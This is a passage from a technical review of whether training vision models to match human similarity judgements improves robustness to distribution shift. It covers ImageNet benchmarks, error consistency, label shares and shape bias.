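| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 65.7% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.4% | 65.8% | 4.7% | 39.6% |
| ViT-B, ordinary | 75.8% | 61.6% | 11.4% | 32.8% |
| T2T-14 | 81.6% | 70.9% | 24.1% | 44.7% |
| Estimated transformer | 77.6% | 64.5% | 15.3% | 36.5% |

On ImageNet-A, the AligNet model is about 10 points ahead of the convolutional networks but level with the estimated transformer. On ImageNet-R, it is nearly 4 points ahead of the estimated transformer but roughly level with the convolutional networks. On ImageNet-V2, it is close to both. Whether AligNet appears to add effective robustness therefore depends on which models set the baseline, and it does not clearly beat both kinds on any of the three sets.

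This check covers one student and mixes linear probes with complete classifiers, and a line drawn through two models is a weak baseline. A proper test would fit the line to linear probes on many unretrained models and then check whether the AligNet students lie above it. Until someone does this, better general recognition is still enough to explain the ViT-B results.

### Varied data as a source of robustness

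The teacher explanation assumes that the robustness students inherit came from their teachers' broad training data. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, which lost about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, half the usual drop. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the written prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and captions together in the representation.

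To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original text that Flickr users wrote for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both networks showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP.

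They also kept the varied web images but removed nearly all the language. They trained a network on the YFCC images without captions, then taught it ImageNet classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection reached 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts brought no real gain, and contrastive training on ImageNet alone brought little or none. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images, which left their source as the main cause.

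SigLIP shows how large the effect of data can be. After AligNet training, it scores 82.8% on ordinary ImageNet and 81.4% on ImageNet-R. Liu and colleagues tested XciT-L, a transformer trained only on ImageNet. It has nearly the same ordinary accuracy (83.0%) but scores 46.2% on ImageNet-R. The 35-point difference cannot come from AligNet, because retraining slightly lowered the SigLIP models' accuracy on ImageNet-R.

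More images of a similar kind help much less. Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary ViT-B with one first trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 11.4% to 44.5% on ImageNet-A and from 75.8% to 84.6% on ordinary images. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained without the extra data, reaches 41.3% on ImageNet-A and 84.3% on ordinary images. Comparing these two models with similar accuracy on ordinary images, the larger collection seems to have added only about 3 points on ImageNet-A.

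Later studies broadly support the view that variety in training data matters more than quantity. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) kept the CLIP model, training process and class distribution fixed and changed only the mixture of visual styles in the training data. More varied styles helped models recognise objects in new styles, and in familiar styles that they had seen only with other classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models of identical design trained on different collections. A much larger but less carefully filtered collection brought minimal benefit, and the model trained on the smaller collection did better against some attacks. That study mostly concerns images altered to mislead a model, so it is weaker evidence about natural changes.

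Network design can also matter. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's transformer with Mamba, a different way of processing sequences. Its models were trained on about 12 million captioned images. On ImageNet-O, a companion set to ImageNet-A, they beat a standard CLIP trained on 167 times as many images. Averaged over five ImageNet variants, the best version scored 2 points higher than the best transformer trained for comparison. This counts against scale as a complete explanation, but it provides little evidence about variety in the training data and involves no human judgements.

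Training on varied data may not make a model robust to change in general, since the effective robustness of models trained on LAION disappeared when Shi and colleagues applied their correction. These models may do well on sketches because they saw many in training. A student that copies such a model would then inherit its familiarity with particular kinds of image, which may not help with kinds the teacher rarely saw.

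### What the human judgements add

On BREEDS, the retrained teacher improved and some students beat it, so Muttenthaler and colleagues can reply that simple copying does not explain those results. But students can also surpass a teacher without human data. In the control, five students started below the original teacher's 44.2% agreement with people on THINGS and ended above it, at 46 to 50%. Training on triplets built from clusters evidently has an effect beyond copying, which might also explain the BREEDS results.

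The changes in the models' representations support the reply more strongly. The table compares the earlier figures for the AligNet ViT-B with those for the control. A negative number again means that a pair moved relatively closer together. The control values come from the regression that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to the changes.

| Relation between the two images | AligNet | Control |
|---|---|---|
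| same narrow category | −1.73 | +1.78 |
| same basic category | −1.51 | +1.45 |
| same broad category | −0.75 | −0.83 |
| different broad categories | +0.40 | −0.10 |

Both AligNet and the control moved images from the same broad category closer together, but only AligNet did this for two photographs of the same kind of thing. In the control, two golden retrievers moved apart. The human judgements, rather than the teacher, therefore seem to have reduced the influence of pose, setting and lighting in AligNet. But part of the difference may come from the starting point, because ordinary classifier training already pulls images of one class together, and copying a teacher that also records style and setting would spread them out again. Despite the wider spacing, the control students learned well from single examples.

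To find out whether AligNet or the control was closer to human judgement, Muttenthaler and colleagues searched each ImageNet category for the pairs of images whose similarity differed most between the two models. They took 100 pairs that AligNet represented as much more similar than the control did, and 100 with the opposite pattern. The pairs included images of golf carts, red pandas and tape players. The control seemed to separate images by features such as colour versus black and white, pixelation and style.

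Forty-nine people then rated how similar the content of each pair was, from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and −0.12 with the control's, and the second correlation is not reliably different from zero. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet represented as more similar.

The experiment gives good evidence that human judgements changed how ViT-B represents images within a category, and that the teacher alone would not have produced this change. The size of the contrast is less informative, because pairs chosen for maximum disagreement tend to make one model look good and the other bad. Participants were also told to ignore superficial visual features, which favours a model that does the same.

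The ratings also measure similarity, and a model can represent a colour photograph and a black-and-white one as alike without labelling either more accurately. If the change did improve recognition, ImageNet-R would be a good place to see it, because its images differ from photographs mainly in style. The average gain there was only 1.4 points, and nobody has reported how much of that the control would have achieved.

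## The case that robustness and human alignment are separate properties

AligNet made models agree much more closely with people but barely improved their accuracy on artworks and other renditions. This result is unsurprising if human alignment and robustness are separate properties, because a model can then have either without the other.

Neither property requires the other by definition. A model could assign each kind of object a random position in its representation and put all photographs of that object there, whatever the light or background. Its answers would never change with the conditions, but it would agree with people on only about a third of triplets. Another model could memorise people's judgements of the 1,854 THINGS photographs and place every other photograph at random. It would score as well as any model can on THINGS, but fail on new photographs of the same objects in different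 light.

Real models are less extreme, so the practical question is how closely robustness and human alignment are related. A few counterexamples are enough to show that neither guarantees the other, but showing that they are unrelated across models would take much more evidence. The weak correlations that Sucholutsky and Griffiths found are slight evidence that they are related.

### Error consistency

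Much of the evidence for separateness compares the errors of models and people rather than their similarity judgements. Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on quite different images. Error consistency, usually written κ (kappa), measures how far their errors fall on the same ones. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers agree often by chance alone, so the formula subtracts the agreement that their accuracies a₁ and a₂ would produce if their errors were unrelated:

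chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. If a person and three models each label 80 of 100 dim photographs correctly, chance agreement between the person and each model is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

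| Model | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 8 | 16 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| B | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Model A mostly fails on photographs that the person also gets wrong, perhaps because the object is in deep shadow. Model C fails only on photographs that the person finds easy, perhaps because the background is leafy. The three models get the same score on every accuracy-based measure of robustness.

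*More Accurate, Less Human* explains in statistical terms why a model can be accurate without making human-like errors. Accuracy is a model's average correctness over all items, while error consistency is a rescaled covariance between its correctness on each item and the share of people who get that item right. In the paper's tests of visual grouping, SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its correctness had a correlation of only 0.53 with human accuracy on the same items. The correlation was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose AI model.

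People differ widely on this measure too. Between pairs of the ten people in that study, κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 and averaged 0.49. The strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59 against the group, close to the 0.62 of the most typical person. On that task, at least, some models' errors are about as human-like as a person's.

Accuracy still limits how high κ can go. If a person labels 80% of images correctly and a model 95%, κ cannot exceed 0.35, even if the person also mislabels every image the model gets wrong. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, the limit falls to 0.08. A model that becomes more robust than people must therefore lose error consistency at some point, whatever features it uses. This limit explains some of the apparent separation between robustness and human-like errors.

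κ also concerns labels, while "human-aligned" in the AligNet work refers to similarity. A model could group images as people do and still recognise a blurred mug that people cannot. This would lower its κ without making its grouping less human.

### Human errors on distorted images

Many comparisons of this kind use Model-vs-Human, a public test suite that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2021. It contains 17 sets of distorted images and 85,120 answers from 90 people, who sorted the images into 16 categories. The distortions include blur, noise, reduced contrast and changes of artistic style. The suite does not place objects against new backgrounds or light them from new directions.

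Imagen, a text-to-image generator that researchers adapted to classify images, achieved unusually high error consistency with humans. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) traced this to Imagen shrinking its input images, which removes fine detail much as a blur does, rather than to a more human kind of vision learned from generating images. Putting a suitable blur filter in front of ordinary classifiers made the errors of most tested models more human-like, and the best model exceeded Imagen's error consistency. Optimising the filter to maximise error consistency also produced a blur.

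They suggest that the filter imitates the human eye, which picks up little fine detail when an image appears only briefly. If so, some human errors in the suite reflect the short viewing time rather than how people organise objects. The filter does not change the model's weights, so error consistency can rise without any improvement in what the model has learned.

In earlier work, by contrast, training on blurred images brought only modest gains. Wolff and colleagues suspect that such training makes a model less sensitive to blur and so changes which images it gets wrong. If they are right, making a model more robust in one way can make its errors less like those of people, who remain sensitive to blur.

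Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested the effect of generative training more directly. They kept the network design, its size and the training data fixed and varied only what the network learned to do. A classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative model learns p(x), which says how probable the image itself is. One network can learn both, because

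log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The researchers rescaled the classification and generative terms to have a comparable influence on training, then weighted the first by 1 − α and the second by α. They trained 11 versions, from a pure classifier (α = 0) to a purely generative model (α = 1). Error consistency on distorted images peaked at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6, but it stayed below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, another image generator. People reach a κ of about 0.39 with one another on this test.

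The low score at α = 1 is expected because that network never learns to assign labels. The mixed networks' advantage over the pure classifier is more informative because more data or a larger model cannot explain it. Chang Ortega and colleagues attribute the higher scores of Imagen and Stable Diffusion to broader training data and language, but the blur that Wolff and colleagues found is a strong alternative explanation, at least for Imagen.

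The best mixture also depended on which aspect of human vision the test measured. A setting of about 0.3 was best for relying on the same parts of an image as people do, and about 0.8 was best for matching how people's answers divide on ambiguous pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that human alignment does not guarantee robustness or safety, partly because a human-like model may copy human mistakes.

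### Distortions matched by human difficulty

Averaging error consistency over a whole test suite mixes slightly blurred photographs with images that nobody can recognise. The settings of a blur filter and a noise generator also have no common unit. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with unequal difficulty by dividing each model's errors by AlexNet's, but a scale of that kind inherits the peculiarities of the chosen network. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, instead used the Model-vs-Human data to measure how much each distortion troubles people:

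difficulty score = (mean logit accuracy, distorted − mean logit accuracy, undistorted) / standard deviation, undistorted

The logit conversion is the one used for effective robustness, and the standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary on undistorted images. Suppose people correctly label 90% of undistorted images and 70% of images at one level of blur, and the standard deviation is 0.4 on the logit scale. The logits are 2.20 and 0.85, so the difficulty score is (0.85 − 2.20) / 0.4, or about −3.4. A noise level with the same score is equally hard for people, even if the images look very different.

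Xu and colleagues calculated the score for 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four participants for each. They used statistical clustering to sort the combinations into four groups. In the easiest group, people did about as well as on undistorted images, and in the hardest they were guessing. They left out the hardest group because agreement between a model and a person who is guessing does not show whether the two share strategies. The main comparison used two groups, called mild and strong distortions here.

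The grouping is consistent with the errors people make. Which categories people confused depended much more on how difficult a distortion was than on its type. People tended to misclassify the same images when distortions were mild, often giving the same wrong label, but their errors varied more from person to person when distortions were strong.

To compare models with people, Xu and colleagues combined κ with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people under the same distortion. A ratio of 1 would mean the model's errors resemble a person's as closely as another person's do.

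On mild distortions, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers such as ViT. On strong distortions, the transformers matched the vision-language models, and both made more human-like errors than the convolutional networks. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but the abstract, results and discussion give the order used here.) Under strong blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero.

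The transformers are the clearest evidence that robustness and human alignment are separate. Their errors were the least human-like on mild distortions, although they were often at least as accurate as the other models. Their errors may seem less human-like partly because a very accurate model cannot reach a high κ with less accurate people.

The convolutional networks fail much as people do on slightly damaged images, but not on badly damaged ones. A human-likeness score measured under easy conditions may therefore not hold under hard ones, which weakens the argument that a model aligned on ordinary photographs will remain aligned when conditions change.

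The two ways of comparing errors can also give different results. At low contrast, largely the same images were hard for people and models, but their wrong answers differed. No model came close to the level of agreement among people, although the limit on κ again lowers the maximum score for models that are more accurate than people.

The three families also had different training data, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of network design. Xu and colleagues leave the cause open, but they report that the errors of vision-language models built on a convolutional network were more human-like on mild distortions than on strong ones, as were those of ordinary convolutional networks. This suggests design has some effect even after training on captions.

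### Robust classifiers and human categories

Reznik and colleagues designed pictures to make four classifiers disagree. All four were resistant to tiny pixel changes, but they agreed with people only about half the time. The design forces that average, so the researchers also checked how a classifier with human-like categories would have scored. They simulated people who chose according to one classifier's probabilities and disagreed with each other to a realistic degree. That classifier matched the simulated answers 85.5 to 87.9% of the time, even on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. None of the four stood out in this way when compared with real people, as a classifier with human-like categories would have.

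The classifiers often disagreed with participants even on pictures that people found clear. When all ten participants gave a picture the same label, the classifiers agreed with them only 45 to 55% of the time. When a participant said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with that participant 48 to 53% of the time, while the majority of other people did so about 93% of the time.

This may be because these classifiers were trained to keep the same answer when each colour value in a photograph changes by at most 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. That constrains their answers only for images very close to the training photographs, so it doesn't determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should fall among images further away.

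This kind of robustness is very different from robustness to a new background or evening light, either of which changes thousands of pixels by much more than 4 steps. The results show that a model can be robust in this narrower sense without having human-like categories, but they do not show whether a model that handles backgrounds and lighting well must group objects as people do.

Some evidence suggests that robustness and human alignment are related, even when the robustness is to tiny changes. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which images designed to change the output of robust networks also changed what people saw and how monkey neurons responded. In earlier work by Golan and colleagues with small, simple images, people tended to agree with a robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Robust training therefore seems to bring models somewhat closer to people without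 giving the models human categories.

Hoak and colleagues also found only a loose relation between human likeness and resistance to attack. Both studies suggest that the two properties are related but that neither guarantees the other.

### Accuracy, size and data augmentation

The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested make it doubtful that human alignment comes automatically with better models. If it did, the distinction between robustness and alignment would matter less, because ordinary progress would bring both. The table lists each classifier's size, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and under a standard attack, and two measures of its agreement with people on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The confidence-weighted score gives more weight to answers that the person and the model were confident about. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0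 meaning no relation.

| Classifier | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.10 |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.15 |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.07 |

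Swin-L is more than four times the size of ResNet-101 and 20 points more accurate under attack, but it is no closer to people on either measure. The small differences in the last two columns are not statistically reliable.

Models can be compared more fairly on pictures made so that two other classifiers disagree about them, because these pictures were not designed to exploit the tested model's own weaknesses. Agreement with people rose to between 65 and 72% on these pictures, and ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than ViT-B and Swin-L did. ResNet-101 also had the shortest training and less data augmentation (cropping, recolouring or mixing training images). Extra size, training and augmentation did not bring a model's categories closer to human ones in this comparison. But the classifiers differ in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot show that size, training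 or augmentation made alignment worse.

Across 17 other robust classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a model's agreement with people and its size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack. The estimates ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With so few models, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate one, although a strong positive correlation is unlikely.

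Similarity judgements give much the same result. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that models that were larger or more accurate on ImageNet did not reliably agree more closely with people. Generative training does not reliably help either. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Linhardt and colleagues in which latent diffusion image generators did no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on odd-one-out tasks. Stable Diffusion is also a latent diffusion model, yet it makes comparatively human-like errors on distorted images.

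More varied training data, which tend to improve both properties, remain the exception.

### Counter-evidence from primate vision

The results that fit least well with the view that robustness and human alignment are separate come from video studies. Researchers show a macaque monkey and a network the same videos and measure how well the network's internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT).

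*Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) added a test of changed appearance. The researchers trained simple decoders on IT and artificial network responses to natural videos, then applied them to versions that kept the motion but removed shape and texture. The IT decoders still worked, while the network decoders failed for every class of network in the study.

Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, found an exception to this separation in predictive world models, which learn by predicting how a scene will develop. Most networks trained to recognise the content of videos did poorly when appearance changed and motion stayed the same, while people and macaque IT handled the change well. The predictive models also handled it well, and they matched IT more closely than any other type of video model.

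*Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* reports a similar pattern among 1,280 models. Those that best predicted neural responses were also best at matching shapes across different textures. Video models trained to predict missing content came closest to both the brain recordings and human behaviour. In *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better*, I Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded that recognition generalises better across different kinds of image in brain-aligned models.

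In *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar tested people and models on videos of camouflaged animals. People estimated an animal's position and size more accurately when it moved. Image models did not improve with motion, but several video models did, and those that more closely matched the inferior temporal (IT) cortex reproduced the human pattern better. Image and video models were about equally accurate on still images, so testing on those alone would have missed this difference.

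Together these studies are good evidence that human likeness and robustness are related, but they do not show that one produces the other. For example, learning to predict video could teach a network to follow objects through changes in appearance and, separately, make its activity more like that of IT. Even the best models in Kar's study did not reproduce the brain's shift from early activity that depends mainly on appearance to later activity that follows motion regardless of appearance.

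These studies also mostly measure human likeness by how well a network matches neurons, not people's similarity judgements, and a network could match one without the other. Motion gives the video models a cue that photographs lack, so a model that recognises a lizard by the way it runs may do no better than others on a still photograph of the lizard at dusk.

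## Whether the kind of human judgement matters

"Human-aligned" can mean agreement with different kinds of human judgement. Researchers have asked people which of three objects is the odd one out, which of two pictures looks more like a third, which parts of a photograph help identify the object, and what a tiny, blurred photograph shows. Models trained on these answers learn different things, some of which may not help when the lighting or background changes.

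### Coarse and fine agreement can come apart

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* compared how easily people could understand the features of six vision transformers, meaning the patterns each network detects in images. In one test, participants studied examples of what a feature responds to, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. The researchers called success on this test localizability and checked whether it correlated with several kinds of human alignment. NIGHTS, in the table, is a collection of close visual comparisons between pictures of the same kind of thing.

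| Human judgement that the model matches | Rank correlation with localizability |
|---|---|
| THINGS, coarse similarity | 0.84 |
| Levels, coarse triplets | 0.71 |
| Levels, fine triplets | 0.20 |
| Image regions that people use | 0.14 |
| NIGHTS, fine similarity | −0.41 |

With only six models, just the first of these correlations is statistically reliable. Still, the table limits how far the two kinds of alignment can have gone together in these six models. If two rankings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, their correlation with each other cannot exceed r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]. For THINGS and NIGHTS this gives

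0.84 × (−0.41) + √[(1 − 0.84²)(1 − 0.41²)] ≈ 0.15

So the models that agreed best with people about broad categories were not, in general, the ones that agreed best about close comparisons.

Even on "coarse alignment", two studies rank ViT-B and DINOv2 in opposite orders. In one, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B had the most localizable features of the six models and DINOv2 the least, so a correlation of 0.84 is possible only if ViT-B matched THINGS better than DINOv2 did. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured 35% agreement for ViT-B and 51% for DINOv2 before retraining. The two studies may have used different ViT-B weights or calculated agreement differently, and either difference would be enough to reverse a ranking of models by how human-like they are.

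The study measured how understandable features are, not how well a model performs when conditions change. Still, it suggests that a robustness result obtained with one kind of human judgement may not hold for another.

### Coarse similarity through a linear map

Before AligNet, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used the THINGS choices to align models with human judgements in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. They kept each model frozen and fitted a linear map on top of it, so that the pair people had chosen as most similar became the closest pair in the transformed representation. The simple version of this method changed the fine structure of the representation so much that the models performed worse on other tasks.

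Their remedy, called gLocal, adds a requirement about neighbours. For a large set of ImageNet photographs, a softmax turns each image's similarities to the others into shares. The shares after the transformation have to stay close to the shares before it:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with human choices + α × change in neighbour shares + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

The constant α balances the two aims, and the last term is the penalty that AligNet also uses. With this addition, the transformed representations did considerably better at learning from few examples and at anomaly detection (spotting images that do not belong with a familiar set).

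The neighbour term has a drawback for robustness. If a photograph of a lizard on leaves starts out with other leafy photographs among its nearest neighbours, the term rewards the map for keeping them there. The THINGS choices do little to counteract this because they include only one photograph of each object. gLocal is therefore likely to improve the relations between kinds of object, which matter for subpopulation shift, more than the stability of one object's representation across different photographs. Few-shot learning and anomaly detection do not test that stability.

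The neighbour term preserves what the model has already learned, which matters because training whole networks directly on the human choices in the THINGS dataset usually lowered their one-shot accuracy.

### Close visual comparisons

For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) generated pictures with a text-to-image model and showed people a reference picture and two variations. People picked the variation that looked more like the reference. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has about 20,000 triplets on which the participants agreed. Because all three pictures in a triplet show the same category, people have to judge similarity by pose, colour, layout or the number of objects. Researchers often call this mid-level similarity.

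The judgements enter training through a margin. With d for distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and m for the margin,

loss = max(0, m − [d(reference, rejected) − d(reference, chosen)])

If m is 0.05, the chosen picture is at distance 0.20 and the rejected one is at 0.23, then the gap is 0.03 and the loss is 0.02. Training widens the gap until it reaches 0.05, after which the triplet has no further effect. DreamSim, which combines several pretrained models tuned in this way, matched about 96% of human choices on new triplets. That is far above any score on THINGS, but Fu and colleagues had removed the triplets on which people disagreed, so the noise ceiling was much higher too.

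Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested what such tuning does to general-purpose vision models in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* The tuned models improved at counting objects, dividing an image into regions, estimating depth and finding other pictures of a particular item. They were also better at selecting useful examples for a language model to consult. But they became less accurate at classifying natural images on some standard datasets. Tuning on other datasets instead of NIGHTS, including THINGS, brought smaller benefits or none.

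This pattern makes sense if the tuning makes layout, position and quantity more prominent in the representation. Counting and depth estimation need that information, but a classifier could label an image "dog" without it.

Training on human similarity judgements may even make a model less robust to changed conditions. Suppose a reference picture shows a mug in daylight, one variation shows the same mug at dusk, and a second shows a slightly different mug in daylight. Many people would reasonably call the second variation more similar to the reference, because judging which picture looks more similar is different from judging whether it shows the same object. A model trained on that answer learns to register the light, which is irrelevant to the mug's identity.

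Sundaram and colleagues reported that performance largely held up in specialised areas such as medical images and frames from 3D environments, which they describe as out of distribution. Those tests show that the tuning doesn't ruin a model's performance on unfamiliar material, but they don't present the same object under two conditions. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) showed that small adversarial changes can mislead similarity measures of the DreamSim type, even though these measures closely match human choices on ordinary pictures.

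### The parts of an image that people find informative

A model can also learn where people look for evidence. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used data from ClickMe, an online game in which players marked the parts of a photograph that they thought would best help a partner recognise the object. The players' pooled marks give a map of informative regions for each of nearly 200,000 ImageNet images.

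A network has a comparable map. Its gradient shows how much the score for the correct class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Fel and colleagues added the difference between the two maps to ordinary training, in a method they call the neural harmonizer:

loss = classification error + λ × mismatch between the network's map and the human map

They calculated the mismatch at several levels of detail, so that a network would match the general region before the exact pixels. Among the 84 existing networks they examined, the more accurate ones matched the human maps less closely. Harmonised networks matched people better and classified ordinary photographs at least as well.

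There is a good argument that this should help when surroundings change, since a network that relies on the lizard's head loses less when the leaves disappear. However, the training only constrains the network's sensitivity to small pixel changes in the photographs it sees, so the network might respond to the head in those photographs and still respond to sand in others. People's marks also show which region matters but not what they see in it, so a network could attend to the head and use only its scaly texture. This is compatible with the finding in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that attending to the same regions as people did not make a network's features easier for people to understand.

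The follow-up on robustness, *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), studied adversarial changes. It found that successful attacks on harmonised networks tended to be visible and to alter the parts of an image that people use for recognition. Such attacks are easier to notice and might also confuse a person. This finding is direct evidence of a more human-like weakness, but not of robustness to new backgrounds or lighting.

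### The spread of human labels

In the methods so far, people compared images or pointed to parts of them. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) instead asked people what each image showed. They collected about 50 answers for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each class for each image.

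These shares replace the single correct label in training. With p for the human shares and q for the network's probabilities, the loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p(class) × ln q(class)

Suppose 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog. One network assigns a probability of 0.98 to cat and 0.01 to dog, and another assigns 0.70 and 0.30.

| Training label | Confident network | Divided network |
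|---|---|---|
| "cat" only | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| human shares | 1.40 | 0.61 |

The confident network scores better against ordinary labels, but the divided one scores better against the shares of people who chose each label. Those shares also show that this particular cat looks somewhat like a dog and nothing like a truck.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to make out because of the angle, the cropping or the low resolution. People's answers vary more on these images. Unlike the THINGS choices, the labels therefore capture some of the effect of viewing conditions on human recognition of each image.

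Peterson and colleagues tested the trained networks on image sets that were increasingly unlike the training images. The closest sets were held-out CIFAR-10 images and newly collected photographs of the same kind. ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to CIFAR size, were less similar, and the least similar set included related animals and objects, such as ibexes and gazelles for the class "deer". Networks trained on the human shares generalised better than networks trained on single labels, including on the less similar sets, and resisted adversarial changes better.

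Of the results on human signals, this one comes closest to a direct test of robustness. The training images stay the same and only the labels differ, so extra photographs or a stronger teacher cannot explain the gain. Softer labels might explain part of it even without human judgement, because label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small share, also discourages overconfidence. The low resolution of the images matters too. People are rarely torn between cat and dog when they see a large, sharp photograph, so the shares would be close to ordinary labels.

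Collecting 50 answers per image is also expensive. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, reduced the cost by asking each person for probabilities over several classes, and reached comparable performance with far fewer people. AligNet uses human uncertainty too, but about which objects belong together rather than what an image shows.

### Shape and texture

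Shape preference is a human tendency that researchers have tried to reproduce in models, usually without feeding in any human judgements. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) measured it with the cue-conflict test, which uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

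shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so only 22% of the time. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained new networks on the result. The table gives the released networks' shape bias and their mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better).

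| Training images | Shape bias | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 22% | 76.7 |
| stylised | 81% | 77.3 |
| ordinary and stylised | 35% | 69.3 |
| both, then ordinary again | 21% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the strongest shape bias was no more robust to image damage than the original. The last network was more robust than the original, although its shape bias was no higher. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) examined this more systematically in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, partly by training on images with emphasised edges. They found no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness, and concluded that the varied styles produced the robustness and that the shape bias was a by-product. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) similarly found in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that shape bias did not reliably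 predict how 48 networks would generalise.

The score itself is part of the difficulty. A network that gives 20 shape answers and 5 texture answers to 100 pictures has a shape bias of 80%, yet it recognises far fewer shapes than a network with 60 and 30, whose shape bias is 67%. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* provides a real example. When only the outer contour was available, five leading networks answered by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, a texture share of 44%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%, which on the same formula would be 39%. The percentages look close, but people were much better at both. (The tasks differed, since the researchers told people which cue to report, while the networks gave probabilities for both.)

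Recent work has therefore moved towards measuring directly how well models recognise shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images one at a time, instead of setting the cues against each other, and found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as short stretches of outline. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the overall arrangement of parts, using pairs of pictures made from the same pieces arranged into different objects, both of which a model has to recognise. Unlike shape bias, this score predicted other abilities, including robustness to noise. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were among the best models, and neither had been trained on human similarity judgements.

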